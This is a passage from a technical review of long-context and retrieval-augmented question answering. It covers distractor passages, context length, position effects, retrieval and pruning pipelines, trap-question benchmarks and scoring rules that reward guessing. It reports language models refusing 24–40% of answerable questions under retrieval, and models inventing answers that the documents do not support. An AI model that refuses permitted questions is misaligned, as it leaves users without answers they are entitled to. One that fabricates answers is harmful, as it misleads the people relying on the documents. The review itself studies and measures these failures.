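Removing a bad passage also shortens the context, so either change could explain an improvement after filtering. Gao and colleagues tried to separate the two effects with two tests on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, both of which cut the context from about 131,000 tokens to 27,000. The first test started with 80% hard distractors and 20% random passages and removed only hard distractors, about 20,000 tokens at a time. The second started with 20% hard distractors and 80% random passages and removed only random passages.

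As the context was shortened to 47,000 tokens, accuracy improved about equally in both tests, whichever kind of passage was removed. Removing hard distractors led to higher accuracy only in the last step, when their share in the first test fell from 44% to 3%. In a further test, the researchers removed both kinds in proportion, keeping the hard share at 20%, 50% or 80%, and the three accuracy curves largely overlapped. They conclude that most of the gain from filtering comes from shortening the context, and that removing hard distractors adds a separate benefit only when almost none remain.

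The result is useful, but the conclusion may attribute too much to length. Random passages also distract the model. With no hard distractors, Qwen2.5-7B scored 68.0% among repeated sentences and 44.5% among random passages, both at 128,000 tokens. Removing random passages therefore reduces distraction as well as length. The proportional test has a similar problem because it removes hard distractors along with everything else. With half of the distractors hard, cutting the context from 131,000 to 27,000 tokens raises attention to the evidence in the worked example from about 2% to 8%, even if length has no separate effect.

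Under either interpretation, shortening a long and messy context helps, but a filter that leaves a tenth of the misleading passages in place may help less than expected. Gao and colleagues recommend keeping such passages out at the search stage, which the next section covers.

### Length without distractors

Testing whether length alone does damage requires added text that doesn't resemble the evidence. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) put a short problem at the start of the context, the question at the end, and up to 30,000 tokens of unrelated essays in between. In separate runs, they asked the model to copy the problem and question word for word. At 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B copied 970 of 1,000 exam problems perfectly, so it could find the evidence, but its accuracy in solving them still fell by 24.2%.

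Du and colleagues then tried to remove all distraction. They replaced the essays with blank space, and accuracy still dropped. They moved the evidence next to the question, and it dropped again, by up to 20%. Finally, they masked the filler, blocking the model from attending to it but leaving the other tokens' position numbers unchanged. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral 7B still lost at least 7.9 percentage points of accuracy on each of four tasks at 30,000 tokens. The attention formula can't explain that loss, since masked tokens receive no attention.

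In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) objects that masking is a poor stand-in for length because it leaves a long gap in position numbers. Such gaps never occur in training and could themselves reduce accuracy. Liu tested this by having small models look up a four-digit code in up to 32,000 tokens of random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence. Qwen2.5-1.5B found the code at least 96% of the time when the filler was visible, but accuracy fell to about half when Liu masked the same filler at 32,000 tokens.

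Blank space turns out to be a strange filler too. On the exam questions that Du and colleagues used, Qwen2.5-1.5B had these scores with about 4,000 tokens of padding:

| Padding | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 59.1% |
| Neutral text, visible | 57.5% |
| Neutral text, masked | 53.9% |
| Blank space, visible | 36.0% |

This weakens two of Du and colleagues' experiments, which used blank space because it was the least distracting filler they could think of. It doesn't affect their first experiment, in which the filler was ordinary visible prose and the model could recite the problem but not solve it. Liu did not test exam questions with visible neutral text beyond 4,000 tokens, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Added length seems to reduce performance only slightly when a model just has to look something up, and more when it has to reason about what it found. All of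 this evidence comes from small models.

Larger commercial models held up better in tests by Du and colleagues in 2025. With blank space, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 always added three variables correctly, whatever the length. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4o lost 7 to 8.5 points and Gemini 2.0 improved. A Claude model lost 67.6 points on the exam questions but no more than 6 on each of the other three tasks, so the large drop looks more like a quirk of that model on that task than a general weakness.

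Their remedy is to have the model recite the relevant evidence, then answer from a new prompt containing only the recited text and the question. At about 26,000 tokens, this raised Mistral 7B's accuracy on GSM8K from 35.5% to 66.7%. Some of that gain is unrelated to length, since the same procedure raised accuracy from 70.6% to 76.2% without filler. GPT-4o gained up to 4 points on a harder test with many documents. The method depends on a complete recitation, because the second prompt won't contain any evidence the model leaves out.

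### Similar passages

The evidence that similar passages do harm is stronger and covers more models. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, by hiding one sentence in a long text and asking about it. One question was about the best writing advice the author got from a college classmate, which was to write every week. The distractors were similar statements that didn't answer the question, such as advice from a college professor to write every day. A single distractor lowered accuracy and four lowered it further, with larger effects in longer texts. Claude models tended to abstain when unsure, while GPT models were the most likely to give a confident wrong answer.

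Accuracy also depends on how closely the answer's wording matches the question's. Chroma wrote eight answer sentences for each question, some worded more like the question than others. Models handled both kinds in short texts, but as the texts grew longer, accuracy fell faster for the less similar sentences. This fits the attention account, because a correct passage that matches the question poorly starts with a smaller attention margin over the rest of the text. Chroma sells search software for AI systems, so it benefits if people believe long contexts are unreliable, but it has published the code so that others can rerun the tests.

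Chroma's distractors were added to a text, whereas Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, swapped one kind of passage for another. Each context had 20 excerpts of 50 words, one of them with the answer. In the hard version, the other 19 were the top results of a keyword search. In the easier version, 15 of those 19 gave way to low-ranked passages from the same collection. Exact-match accuracy, which requires the precise answer and nothing else, came out as follows:

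| Model | Right excerpt alone | With 19 hard distractors | With 4 hard and 15 weaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 52.5% | 24.5% | 30.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 51.5% | 22.0% | 26.5% |

Length and the number of passages stayed the same, so the recovery must come from the content. But the recovery was small, and most of the loss remained after 15 of the 19 hard distractors were removed. That would be expected if the first few hard distractors do most of the damage, but the weaker passages may also have done harm. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it has no version without hard distractors. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the gain in exact matches could have been due to chance, and it disappeared with 80-word excerpts.

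Liu found by far the largest effect of similar text. The evidence was a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821." When the surrounding text consisted of sentences in the same form, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% in contexts of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Nearly all the damage came from sentences that gave the river a different code, rather than from sentences about the codes of other things, although Liu could separate the two only in contexts of up to 2,000 tokens.

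Those rival sentences are source conflicts, and the experiment gave the model no way to resolve them. If two sentences give different codes for the river, with no date or source, a reader can't tell which is right, and a model that picks the "incorrect" one has not misread anything. The Tarnbrook example would have the same problem if the documents had no titles and the user still expected 412 rather than 640. The finding shows how much contradictions matter, but it is weak evidence of whether a model can ignore a distractor that a careful reader would rule out.

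Liu's measurements of attention are more informative. Across 126,473 trials on five models, the attention left on the evidence explained 35–58% of the variation in how much probability the right answer lost, while context length explained 2–8%. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the right answer lost almost no probability until attention on the evidence fell to about 35%, and then the loss rose steeply. Such a threshold would explain why a few hard distractors harmed Llama-3.1-8B's performance so little in the ink experiment while a hundred harmed it a lot. Liu observed attention without altering it, so the link could still have another cause.

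### Position in the context

Position was the first of these effects to become widely known. *Lost in the Middle* (2023) reported that models answering questions from several documents used information in the middle of the context less than information at the beginning or end. Later results are mixed. Chroma placed its hidden sentence at eleven depths and found no notable difference. *Mixing Matters* (2026) compared types of model on the same ten documents. All did better when the evidence was at the end, but the effect of putting it at the beginning depended on the type. Changing the layout of the prompt could alter the pattern as much as changing the type of model.

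In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) introduced a test called Context Rot Evaluation (unrelated to Chroma's report). It places a school mathematics problem at the end or in the middle of up to 64,000 tokens of other text. When the other text consisted of similar problems with worked solutions, Xiaomi's MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96% of the problems at the end and 8% of those in the middle. When the other text was ordinary news and encyclopedia prose, the model did about equally well in both places.

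So placing the problem in the middle hurt that model only when similar material surrounded it. The five older models in the test often solved the wrong problem. When the problem was in the middle, 76% of their wrong answers matched the correct answer to one of the surrounding problems, compared with 22% when it was at the end. Qwen2.5-7B was an exception. It lost about 30 points when the problem was in the middle of long, unrelated prose, so position can hurt performance even without similar text.

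Newer models did better, but not in every condition. When the problem was placed among worked solutions at 64,000 tokens, three of four newer models scored within 6 points of their results with the problem at the end. The fourth, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, dropped 32 points, compared with 88 for its predecessor. When the problem was placed among unanswered problems, all four still lost between 16 and 56 points, depending on the length. That condition is partly unfair, since a prompt full of unanswered questions leaves some doubt about which one to answer. Each condition also had only 50 problems.

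The test varied the position of the task, whereas in document work the position of the evidence varies and the user can choose where to put the question. At 8,000 tokens, repeating the problem at the end brought all nine models back to within 4 points of their scores with the problem originally placed there. Zhang and colleagues present this repetition as a way to diagnose the failure, not fix it, and at 64,000 tokens two of the four models they checked still fell 10 to 12 points short. Even so, putting the question after the documents takes no extra effort and is a sensible default.

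### How far newer models have moved

The best evidence of progress comes from MRCR, a test that combines length with similar text. It gives the model a long conversation containing several similar requests and asks for the reply to a particular one, such as the third. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), a blog post from March, lists scores for the version with eight similar requests. At one million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 24.5%. GPT-5.4 scored 36.6% between 512,000 and one million tokens. By September, OpenAI reported 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra in that range, and 100% for GPT-6 Astra between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens.

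That is a large change in half a year, and it makes the small models' steep losses above a poor guide to how well the best models find one item among near-copies. It is weaker evidence about reasoning, because Llama-3.1-8B could also recite its evidence almost perfectly while failing to use it, and MRCR would not detect such a failure. The distractors are also different. In MRCR, a request's place in the conversation determines which reply is right, whereas a question about a company's headcount may require the model to notice that a closely matching passage is about the wrong year.

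## Retrieving and filtering documents before the model answers

A passage can't distract a model that never receives it, so most systems select and clean the text first. A full pipeline has six steps, and each can lose evidence along with noise:

| Step | What happens | Noise it removes | Evidence it can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Software picks the passages closest to the question | Almost everything off-topic | Passages with different wording, or without the company's name or the year |
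| Rerank | A slower model reads each passage with the question and reorders the list | Passages that share the question's words but don't answer it | Passages that matter only in combination with others |
| Discard | The system keeps the top few | Weak matches | A needed passage just below the cut-off |
| Compress | A model deletes or summarizes sentences | Off-topic sentences in good passages | Dates, qualifications, and whatever "it" refers to |
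| Order | The system arranges what remains | None, though noise may have less influence | The original sequence of events or argument |
| Answer | The model reads the result | Distractors it manages to ignore | Evidence it overlooks |

Search usually relies on embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) explains that systems cut documents into chunks before embedding them because, in a single embedding for a long document, the main themes obscure specific facts. But a chunk from page 40 of an annual report may read "headcount rose to 412" without naming the company or the year.

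A reranker reads the question and each passage together, which is more accurate than the initial search but too slow for a whole collection. It therefore works only on the search's shortlist and can't add passages the search missed.

### Precision and recall

Suppose someone searches a larger Tarnbrook archive for the company's headcount at the end of each year from 2022 to 2025. The answer requires four passages, one from each annual report, and the search ranks them 1st, 3rd, 8th and 25th. Precision is the share of supplied passages that the answer needs, and recall is the share of needed passages that the system supplies. With ten passages, precision is 3/10 and recall is 3/4. Other cut-offs give:

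| Passages supplied | Needed passages among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 67% | 50% |
| 10 | 3 | 30% | 75% |
| 25 | 4 | 16% | 100% |

When a question needs four figures and retrieval finds only three, recall is 75%, but the model still can't give the fourth. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) measured how often retrieval is incomplete in a collection of 609 news articles, using questions that need two to four facts from different articles. The top ten passages contained at least one needed fact for 82% of the questions, but all the needed facts for only 19%. Similarity search scores each passage separately, so it can't identify which combination a question requires.

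### How many passages to supply, and in what order

Supplying more passages raises recall, but the extra ones often look relevant without containing the answer. *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) tested four models on Natural Questions with increasing numbers of passages. With e5, an embedding search with 90% recall in its top 40 passages, accuracy rose at first and then fell or levelled off. With BM25, a keyword search with 73% recall in its top 40, accuracy mostly kept rising or slipped slightly.

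The difference could mean that e5 finds the answer early, so its later passages mostly add noise, while BM25's later passages still supply missing answers. Jin and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which the right passage was always present and only the wrong ones varied. Accuracy generally fell as they added wrong passages, and those from e5 did more harm than those from BM25. A better search tool returns fewer wrong passages, but the ones it does return look more like the right answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro performed well with random passages but not with the hard distractors.

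*LongRAG* (2024) reports the same trade-off at a larger scale. With 200 short passages, recall reached 91%, but the answers got much worse. Using fewer than ten long passages largely avoided the problem.

Levy, Mazor and colleagues (2025), in *More Documents, Same Length*, tested how the number of documents affects models' answers when the total length stays the same. Each question came with 10 or 20 documents, all Wikipedia paragraphs, of which two to four contained the evidence. They removed some of the other paragraphs and extended the remaining ones with text from the same articles, keeping the evidence in roughly the same place. With fewer documents, most models' scores improved by 5–10% on one question set (MuSiQue) and 10–20% on the other (2WikiMultiHopQA). Qwen2.5 did about equally well with any number.

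Levy and colleagues conclude that handling many documents is a separate difficulty from handling a long context. Their experiment doesn't quite establish that, because it replaced paragraphs that a search had returned for the question with more text from the remaining articles, which probably also reduced the number of hard distractors. Either way, a few long extracts can work better than many short ones of the same total length.

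The best number of passages to retrieve depends on the model. In *LaRA* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), Qwen2.5-72B kept improving as the number of 600-token chunks rose from 5 to 30, while the 7B version did best somewhere in between. Developers should therefore choose the number by testing the model they plan to use.

Researchers recommend two different ways to order the retrieved passages. Jin and colleagues put the highest-ranked passage first, the second-highest last, and so on inwards, so that the weakest passages end up in the middle. This made little difference with few passages but consistently helped with many. *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models* (2025) instead keeps passages in their original document order, and found that this matched or beat more complicated pipelines. Document order makes more sense for extracts from one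 contract or novel, where the sequence carries meaning. Unrelated web pages have no such order, so Jin and colleagues' arrangement is worth trying for them, although newer models may gain less from it if position affects them less.

### Retrieval or the full text

If the documents fit in the context, a system can skip the search and give the model all of them. An early comparison, *Retrieval Augmented Generation or Long-Context LLMs?* (2024), found that full context consistently gave better results than retrieval. For most questions, though, the two methods scored about the same, and they often made the same mistakes.

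Li and colleagues tested eleven models from 2024 on novels, academic papers and financial statements. Retrieval supplied five chunks per document. With documents of up to 128,000 tokens, the average results were:

| Task | Better method | Lead in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Finding one fact | Retrieval | 5.25 |
| Reasoning | Retrieval | 1.39 |
| Comparing parts of the text | Full context | 14.30 |
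| Declining unanswerable questions | Retrieval | 22.36 |
| Overall | Retrieval | 3.68 |

The overall result depends on one model, Mistral Nemo, which scored 15% with full context and 53% with retrieval. Without Mistral Nemo, the two methods score within a quarter of a point of each other. Retrieval's lead on unanswerable questions is much more consistent, since all eleven models did better with it. Full context did better on comparison questions because a search often finds only one of the two passages needed.

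Banerjee and colleagues provide the strongest recent comparison. Each question concerned one of eleven research papers, which it identified only by an author's surname or a few words of the title. Both methods drew on the same eleven papers. One version of retrieval supplied three bare paragraphs, and another added the paper's title, abstract and section headings. A model judge scored the answers from 0 to 1:

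| Model | Full context | Three bare paragraphs | Three paragraphs with titles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.605 | 0.500 | 0.553 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.671 | 0.500 | 0.539 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.697 | 0.474 | 0.566 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.592 | 0.513 | 0.474 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.658 | 0.487 | 0.539 |

Full context scored best for every model, but with only 38 answerable questions, a lead of 0.05 is about two questions. The five models also answered the same questions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Full context also scored best in a larger run with 200 questions and three open-weight models, with leads of 0.07 to 0.24. Adding titles and headings helped four of the five models in the table and adds little overhead.

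Retrieval also led the models to refuse 24–40% of the answerable questions, compared with 13–18% when they had the full context. Some of retrieval's lead on unanswerable questions may therefore come from the models refusing too readily.

On the news articles, the gap was much larger. GPT-5 answered 60% of 50 questions correctly with ten retrieved passages, compared with 86% with full context. The comparison is unfair because the full context always included every needed article plus 20 others, while retrieval had to search all 609. The gap is better read as a measure of how much accuracy drops when searches fail. Even 60% is suspiciously high, since the ten passages contained all the needed facts for only about a fifth of the questions. Either other articles repeated the missing facts, or GPT-5 often reached the right answer from incomplete evidence, which would be a problem for anyone who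 needs grounded answers.

*When Context Overwhelms* (2026) reports that the reasoning model K2-Think-v2 had a hallucination rate on HotpotQA of 10.3% with retrieval and 12.3% with full context. This is weak evidence that retrieval reduces hallucination because the difference is small. The exact-match score was also zero in every configuration because the model's long answers never matched the expected wording.

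Retrieval costs less than having a model read the whole document. *Route Before Retrieve* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that reading 100,000 tokens with Qwen3-235B cost about $0.028, while a retrieval attempt cost less than $0.001. The study had a model choose between the two methods beforehand, using only the question and basic facts about the document, such as its type, length and opening lines. Qwen3-235B made the better choice 53% of the time when asked directly and 70% with written guidelines, a modest success for a choice between two options. For two small answering models, reading the whole document did better on only 18–36% of questions, so always choosing retrieval would have been right at least 64% of the time.

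If the documents fit in the context window, giving a strong model the full text now seems a better default than retrieval for questions that require comparing or combining passages. Retrieval is still necessary for collections that don't fit, and still sensible for weaker models and simple lookups.

### Models that grade and prune passages

Two earlier designs had a model grade passages before relying on them. Self-RAG trains the answering model to decide when to search and to evaluate what it finds. Corrective retrieval, from January 2024, uses a small separate model to grade passages. If that model rates the passages good, the system keeps only their relevant parts. If it rates them poor, the system discards them and searches the web. If it is unsure, the system keeps the relevant parts and also searches the web.

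Both designs depend on how well the grader judges passages. *SoK* (2026), a survey of systems that search repeatedly, warns that a model can misjudge the passages it retrieves. It also reports that commercial legal research tools with retrieval had hallucination rates of up to 33%. One cause it lists is passages that are on topic but don't contain enough information to answer the question. Judging whether passages are sufficient is harder than judging whether they are relevant, and the next section covers how to do it.

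More recent filters select individual sentences. *Provence* (Chirkova, Formal and colleagues, 2025) trains a small model to rerank passages and prune them in the same pass, so pruning adds almost no computation to reranking. To create the training data, Llama-3-8B answered questions from a passage and cited the sentences it used. The small model learned to predict which sentences Llama would cite. It labels each token "keep" or "drop", and retains a sentence if more than half of its tokens are labeled "keep".

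Provence reads all the sentences of a passage together, which matters when one depends on another. One of its test passages splits the answer between "Experiments were conducted using a library" and "Its name is Bergen". A filter that judged each sentence separately might drop either one. *XProvence* (2026) extends the method to other languages.

Across seven question sets, Provence removed between 50% and 80% of the text with little or no loss of accuracy, and on PopQA accuracy improved. The test was fairly easy, though, because each question came with only five passages, most already chosen by a good reranker, and the main answering model was the old Llama-2-7B. It doesn't establish that pruning can restore accuracy in a long context full of near-matches. Gao and colleagues found that removing hard distractors from such contexts brings a separate benefit only when almost none remain. Provence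 also examines one passage at a time, so it can't detect when a seemingly unimportant sentence in one passage explains a figure in another.

Summarizing passages can shorten them further, but Chirkova and colleagues point out that a summarizer can invent facts. An invented fact is worse than an omission because the answering model would use it as evidence, and checking the answer against the summary would not catch the error. Systems that summarize should check the final answer against the original documents.

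A filter can also reason about the passages before choosing what to keep. *Learning to Extract Rational Evidence via Reinforcement Learning for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that filters that extract evidence immediately tend to miss important clues. Its system, EviOmni, writes out its reasoning before extracting the evidence, and training rewards it for results that software can verify. The paper reports better accuracy and more resistance to noise, but the system has to generate extra text for every question.

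A model can also read all the text in parts. *Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* (2025) had a model work through the retrieved pages in smaller windows, which matched or beat reading them all at once and used less than half as many tokens on average. For multiple-choice questions about very long texts, Li and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B answer or decline on each part, then took a vote. Its score rose from 67.7% to 87.9%, compared with 76.0% for GPT-4o without splitting. Some of that gain came from seeing the whole text, since the unsplit versions had their middle sections cut to fit the context limit. Reading in parts works better for questions whose answer is in one place than for questions that combine distant facts.

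### Why relevance filters miss false passages

All of these filters measure how well a passage matches or answers the question, not whether it is true. Suppose the question is how many people Tarnbrook Instruments employed at the end of 2025, and two sentences differ only in giving 412 or 640. Unless a filter learned the figure in training, it has no basis for preferring either sentence. Provence's training has the same limitation, because Llama-3-8B would cite a false sentence that answers the question, and Provence would learn to keep it.

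Filtering can make this problem worse. The press article might state its figure of 640 in one plain sentence, while the annual report puts the correct number in a table under "staff at year end". The article would then probably rank higher, and a strict cut-off could discard the report. The model would receive only the article's figure, so its answer would match the retrieved text but be false. Any later check that used only the remaining passages would not catch the error. Pruning can do similar damage within a passage by deleting the date or a note that a figure is provisional.

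To catch a false passage, a system needs information that a relevance score leaves out, such as who published the passage, when, and what other documents say. It should therefore keep the publisher and date attached to every passage. When two relevant passages contradict each other, it should keep both, because no method for reconciling them can work unless both reach the model.

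## What models do when the documents do not contain the answer

If someone asks what the Porto plant will cost and none of the Tarnbrook documents gives a figure, more searching won't help, and the model should abstain. Researchers use trap questions, whose answers are not in the documents, to test whether models do this.

Writing trap questions by hand is laborious because the writer has to make sure that the answer appears nowhere in a large collection of documents. RIKER, a test introduced in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2025), avoids this work by starting from the answers. A program fills a database with invented people, companies and contracts, then uses templates to turn the records into leases, sales reports and staff evaluations. The database holds every fact in the documents, so it also shows what they lack. Some trap questions are about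 a person or company whose name the program never used. Others are about an optional detail missing from a particular document, such as the pet deposit in a lease with no clause on pets. The correct reply is "Unknown" or "N/A", which software can score without a model judge.

### The RIKER results

Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, ran the test on 35 open-weight models with 172 billion tokens of text. Each model answered every question eight times at each of four temperature settings, which are explained below. These are the lowest fabrication rates (the share of trap questions that got an invented answer) that six of the models reached at any setting:

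| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.19% | 3.19% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 6.35% | 7.36% | Not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.04% | 7.99% | 10.25% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.04% | 13.75% | 69.53% |
| Qwen3 235B | 19.84% | 22.08% | 33.15% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.50% | 56.67% | Not tested |

GLM 4.5 had the lowest fabrication rate of all 35 models at 32,000 tokens, where the median model fabricated about a quarter of the time. At 200,000 tokens, all eleven models tested exceeded 10%, but they did not include the five with the lowest rates at 32,000 tokens, so open models of that generation may be able to do better than 10%. GLM 4.6 is a stronger warning because it invented most of its answers at 200,000 tokens, which could not have been predicted from its rate at 32,000. It therefore makes sense to test a model at the length it will actually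 handle.

Model size was a poor predictor of how often a model fabricated answers. Llama 3.1 fabricated 40% of the time with 8 billion parameters, 50% with 70 billion and 27% with 405 billion. Qwen3 Next, with 80 billion, fabricated less often than all three.

The number of trap questions matters too. Judging by the published rates, the test had about 126 trap questions at 32,000 tokens, so GLM 4.5's 1.19% would be 12 inventions in 1,008 attempts. The 2025 version had only about eleven at that length, and Qwen3 Next fabricated on 40.9% of them, compared with 7.04% in the later study. Roig attributed the high figure to the small question set. Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, which sells AI software to businesses and so has an interest in the subject, although none of the ranked models is its own.

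### Finding facts and holding back

GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B found facts in a single document about equally well, with 91.5% and 90.2% of their answers correct. But on the trap questions, GLM 4.5 Air fabricated answers 3.4% of the time, while Llama did so 49.5% of the time.

A model that always answers from the best-matching passage can do well when every question has an answer. On a trap question, whose answer is not in the documents, even the best match is wrong, and the model has to recognize this. Ordinary retrieval tests don't measure that ability. Roig concludes that finding facts and resisting fabrication are distinct abilities, and suspects that the second needs its own training. The two are still related, since all seven models that fabricated less than 10% of the time at 32,000 tokens also found more than 91% of the facts.

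Developers often set the temperature to zero when they want factual answers. This temperature, which is separate from the attention temperature discussed earlier, controls how the model picks each next token. At zero the model always picks the most probable token, while higher settings sometimes let it pick others. A setting of zero removes chance from the answer, but if the most probable answer is invented, the model will give it every time.

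A temperature above zero produced the lowest fabrication rate in 48 of 90 combinations of model, context length and hardware. Roig takes this as evidence against the usual advice to set the temperature to zero, but three of the four settings compared were above zero. If temperature made no difference, zero should have had the lowest rate in about a quarter of the combinations, and it did in 42 of the 90. Zero may well be the best guess for a model nobody has tested. The better argument against it is that some models get stuck repeating themselves more often at zero in long contexts. At 128,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B did this in 14% of its responses at zero and 2% at one.

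### Newer commercial models

RIKER left out the commercial models that most people use. *HALC-Bench*, which Dilmegani ran in 2026 for the consultancy AIMultiple, tested several of them. Its 204 trap questions are about transcripts of company earnings calls, and each question contains an invented figure. One gives the carbon emissions of DocuSign, a software company, as 8,700 metric tons, although the company's transcript never mentions emissions. Other companies' transcripts in the context often contain similar figures, which act as hard distractors.

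| Model | Context tested | Trap questions failed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1,000,000 tokens | 2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,000,000 tokens | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 850,000 tokens | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1,000,000 tokens | 27% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1,000,000 tokens | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 250,000 tokens | 67% |

Claude Fable 5 passed every question, but it searched the transcripts as a file instead of reading them in its context, so its score reflects both the model and its search tools.

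By mid-2026, the best of these models had nearly solved the test at five times the length at which every RIKER model exceeded 10%. Others from the same companies still failed often. Their failure rates probably overstate fabrication, because the test accepts only "not mentioned". A model that answers "no" to the claim about DocuSign fails, though it may mean only that the transcript doesn't support the claim. AIMultiple also sells AI services, and nobody else appears to have repeated the test. The results are reasonable evidence that some recent models still fail trap questions, but weak evidence for the exact ranking.

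### Why guessing pays

One explanation for this guessing is that tests reward it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, compares models to students taking an exam. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's answer has a probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing is better even when p is tiny. Nine of the ten popular tests it reviews score answers this way.

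Suppose one model answers 70 out of 100 questions correctly and abstains on the rest. Another answers the same 70 correctly, guesses on the other 30 and gets 3 of those right. The second model scores higher, 73 points to 70, although it has given 27 false answers.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

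p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p is greater than t. For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper prints 2, which would actually put the threshold at two-thirds.)

| Chance of being right | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 − 0.40 × 3 = −0.60 | Abstain |
| 75% | 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 | Either |
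| 90% | 0.90 − 0.10 × 3 = 0.60 | Answer |

Under this rule, the cautious model in the example still gets 70 points, while the guesser gets 73 − 81 = −8.

The arithmetic correctly shows what a model should do to maximize its score, but not that tests caused models to guess. The developers of the RIKER models compete on much the same leaderboards, yet their models' fabrication rates at 32,000 tokens range from 1% to 78%. The argument could still hold if developers can train against guessing but lose points for it elsewhere. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) suggests a more direct cause, which is that the reward model used in training gives higher scores to confident, detailed answers. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence that changing the rewards changes the behaviour. It reports that rewarding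 "I don't know" during training reduced wrong answers but also lowered accuracy.

A penalty also helps only if a model can estimate when it is likely to be wrong. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) asked models for their confidence and found that over 73% of responses came with the maximum level, although accuracy was only 40–69%. Models like these would clear a 75% confidence threshold most of the time. Kalai and colleagues suggest checking how a model behaves at different thresholds instead of asking how confident it is. This would detect overconfidence but not correct it.

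Someone has to choose the threshold, and no single value suits every question, since a wrong drug dose does more harm than a wrong film date. Kalai and colleagues concede that any particular value is somewhat arbitrary. They argue that a model can adapt to whatever threshold the instructions state, whereas a hidden penalty forces the developer to guess how cautious the model should be. They also accept that "right", "wrong" and "don't know" are crude categories for a long answer with many claims.

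In document work, a bigger problem than the choice of threshold is that the penalty rule rewards true answers even when the documents don't support them. A model that gave the Porto plant's €24 million budget from memory would earn the point for a hallucination. To discourage fabrication, the scorer has to count an answer as right only if the documents support it. Searching for more documents doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because the usual scoring still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing.

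### How partial evidence encourages answers

Documents that come close to answering a question can make a model more willing to answer it. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a study with Google, provides a way to measure this. It calls a context sufficient for a question if and only if the context contains enough information to give a plausible answer. A plausible answer has to be of the right kind, such as a place for a question about somebody's birthplace, but it doesn't have to be true. The press article alone would be sufficient context for a question about Tarnbrook's headcount, even though its figure of 640 is wrong.

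A passage can be relevant to a question without being sufficient to answer it. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) illustrates this with a question that asks which laboratory's room 404 gave the "Page Not Found" error its code. A passage explaining what causes 404 errors is highly relevant but insufficient, while one saying that the room was at CERN is sufficient. Models can judge sufficiency fairly well. Given instructions and one worked example, Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human labels in 93% of 115 difficult cases.

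Joren and colleagues found that models abstained less often once they had documents:

| Model | Abstained without documents | Abstained with documents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |

Some of that decline is desirable, since documents often supply the answer. The results with insufficient documents are more worrying. According to Rashtchian and Juan, Google's small Gemma model answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no documents and 66.1% with insufficient ones. Questions with insufficient documents may be harder than average, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large difference.

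Joren and colleagues suggest that any context at all may raise a model's confidence. Related passages also contain wrong answers that the model can repeat. A model without documents has no obvious figure to give for the Porto plant, but the Tarnbrook Foods page puts €30 million in its context. That is the right kind of number, next to nearly the right name, and attention gives more weight to close matches.

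Refusing to answer whenever the context is insufficient would discard many correct answers. The leading models in the study were right on 35–62% of questions with insufficient context, sometimes from memory and sometimes by luck on a yes-or-no question. Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence to predict which answers would be wrong, and had the system abstain on the riskiest. This raised accuracy on the questions it answered by up to about 10%, though adding the label did not help for Gemma on one question set. Someone who needs every answer to come from the documents might still prefer to refuse whenever the context is insufficient, since for that purpose correct answers from memory are also hallucinations.

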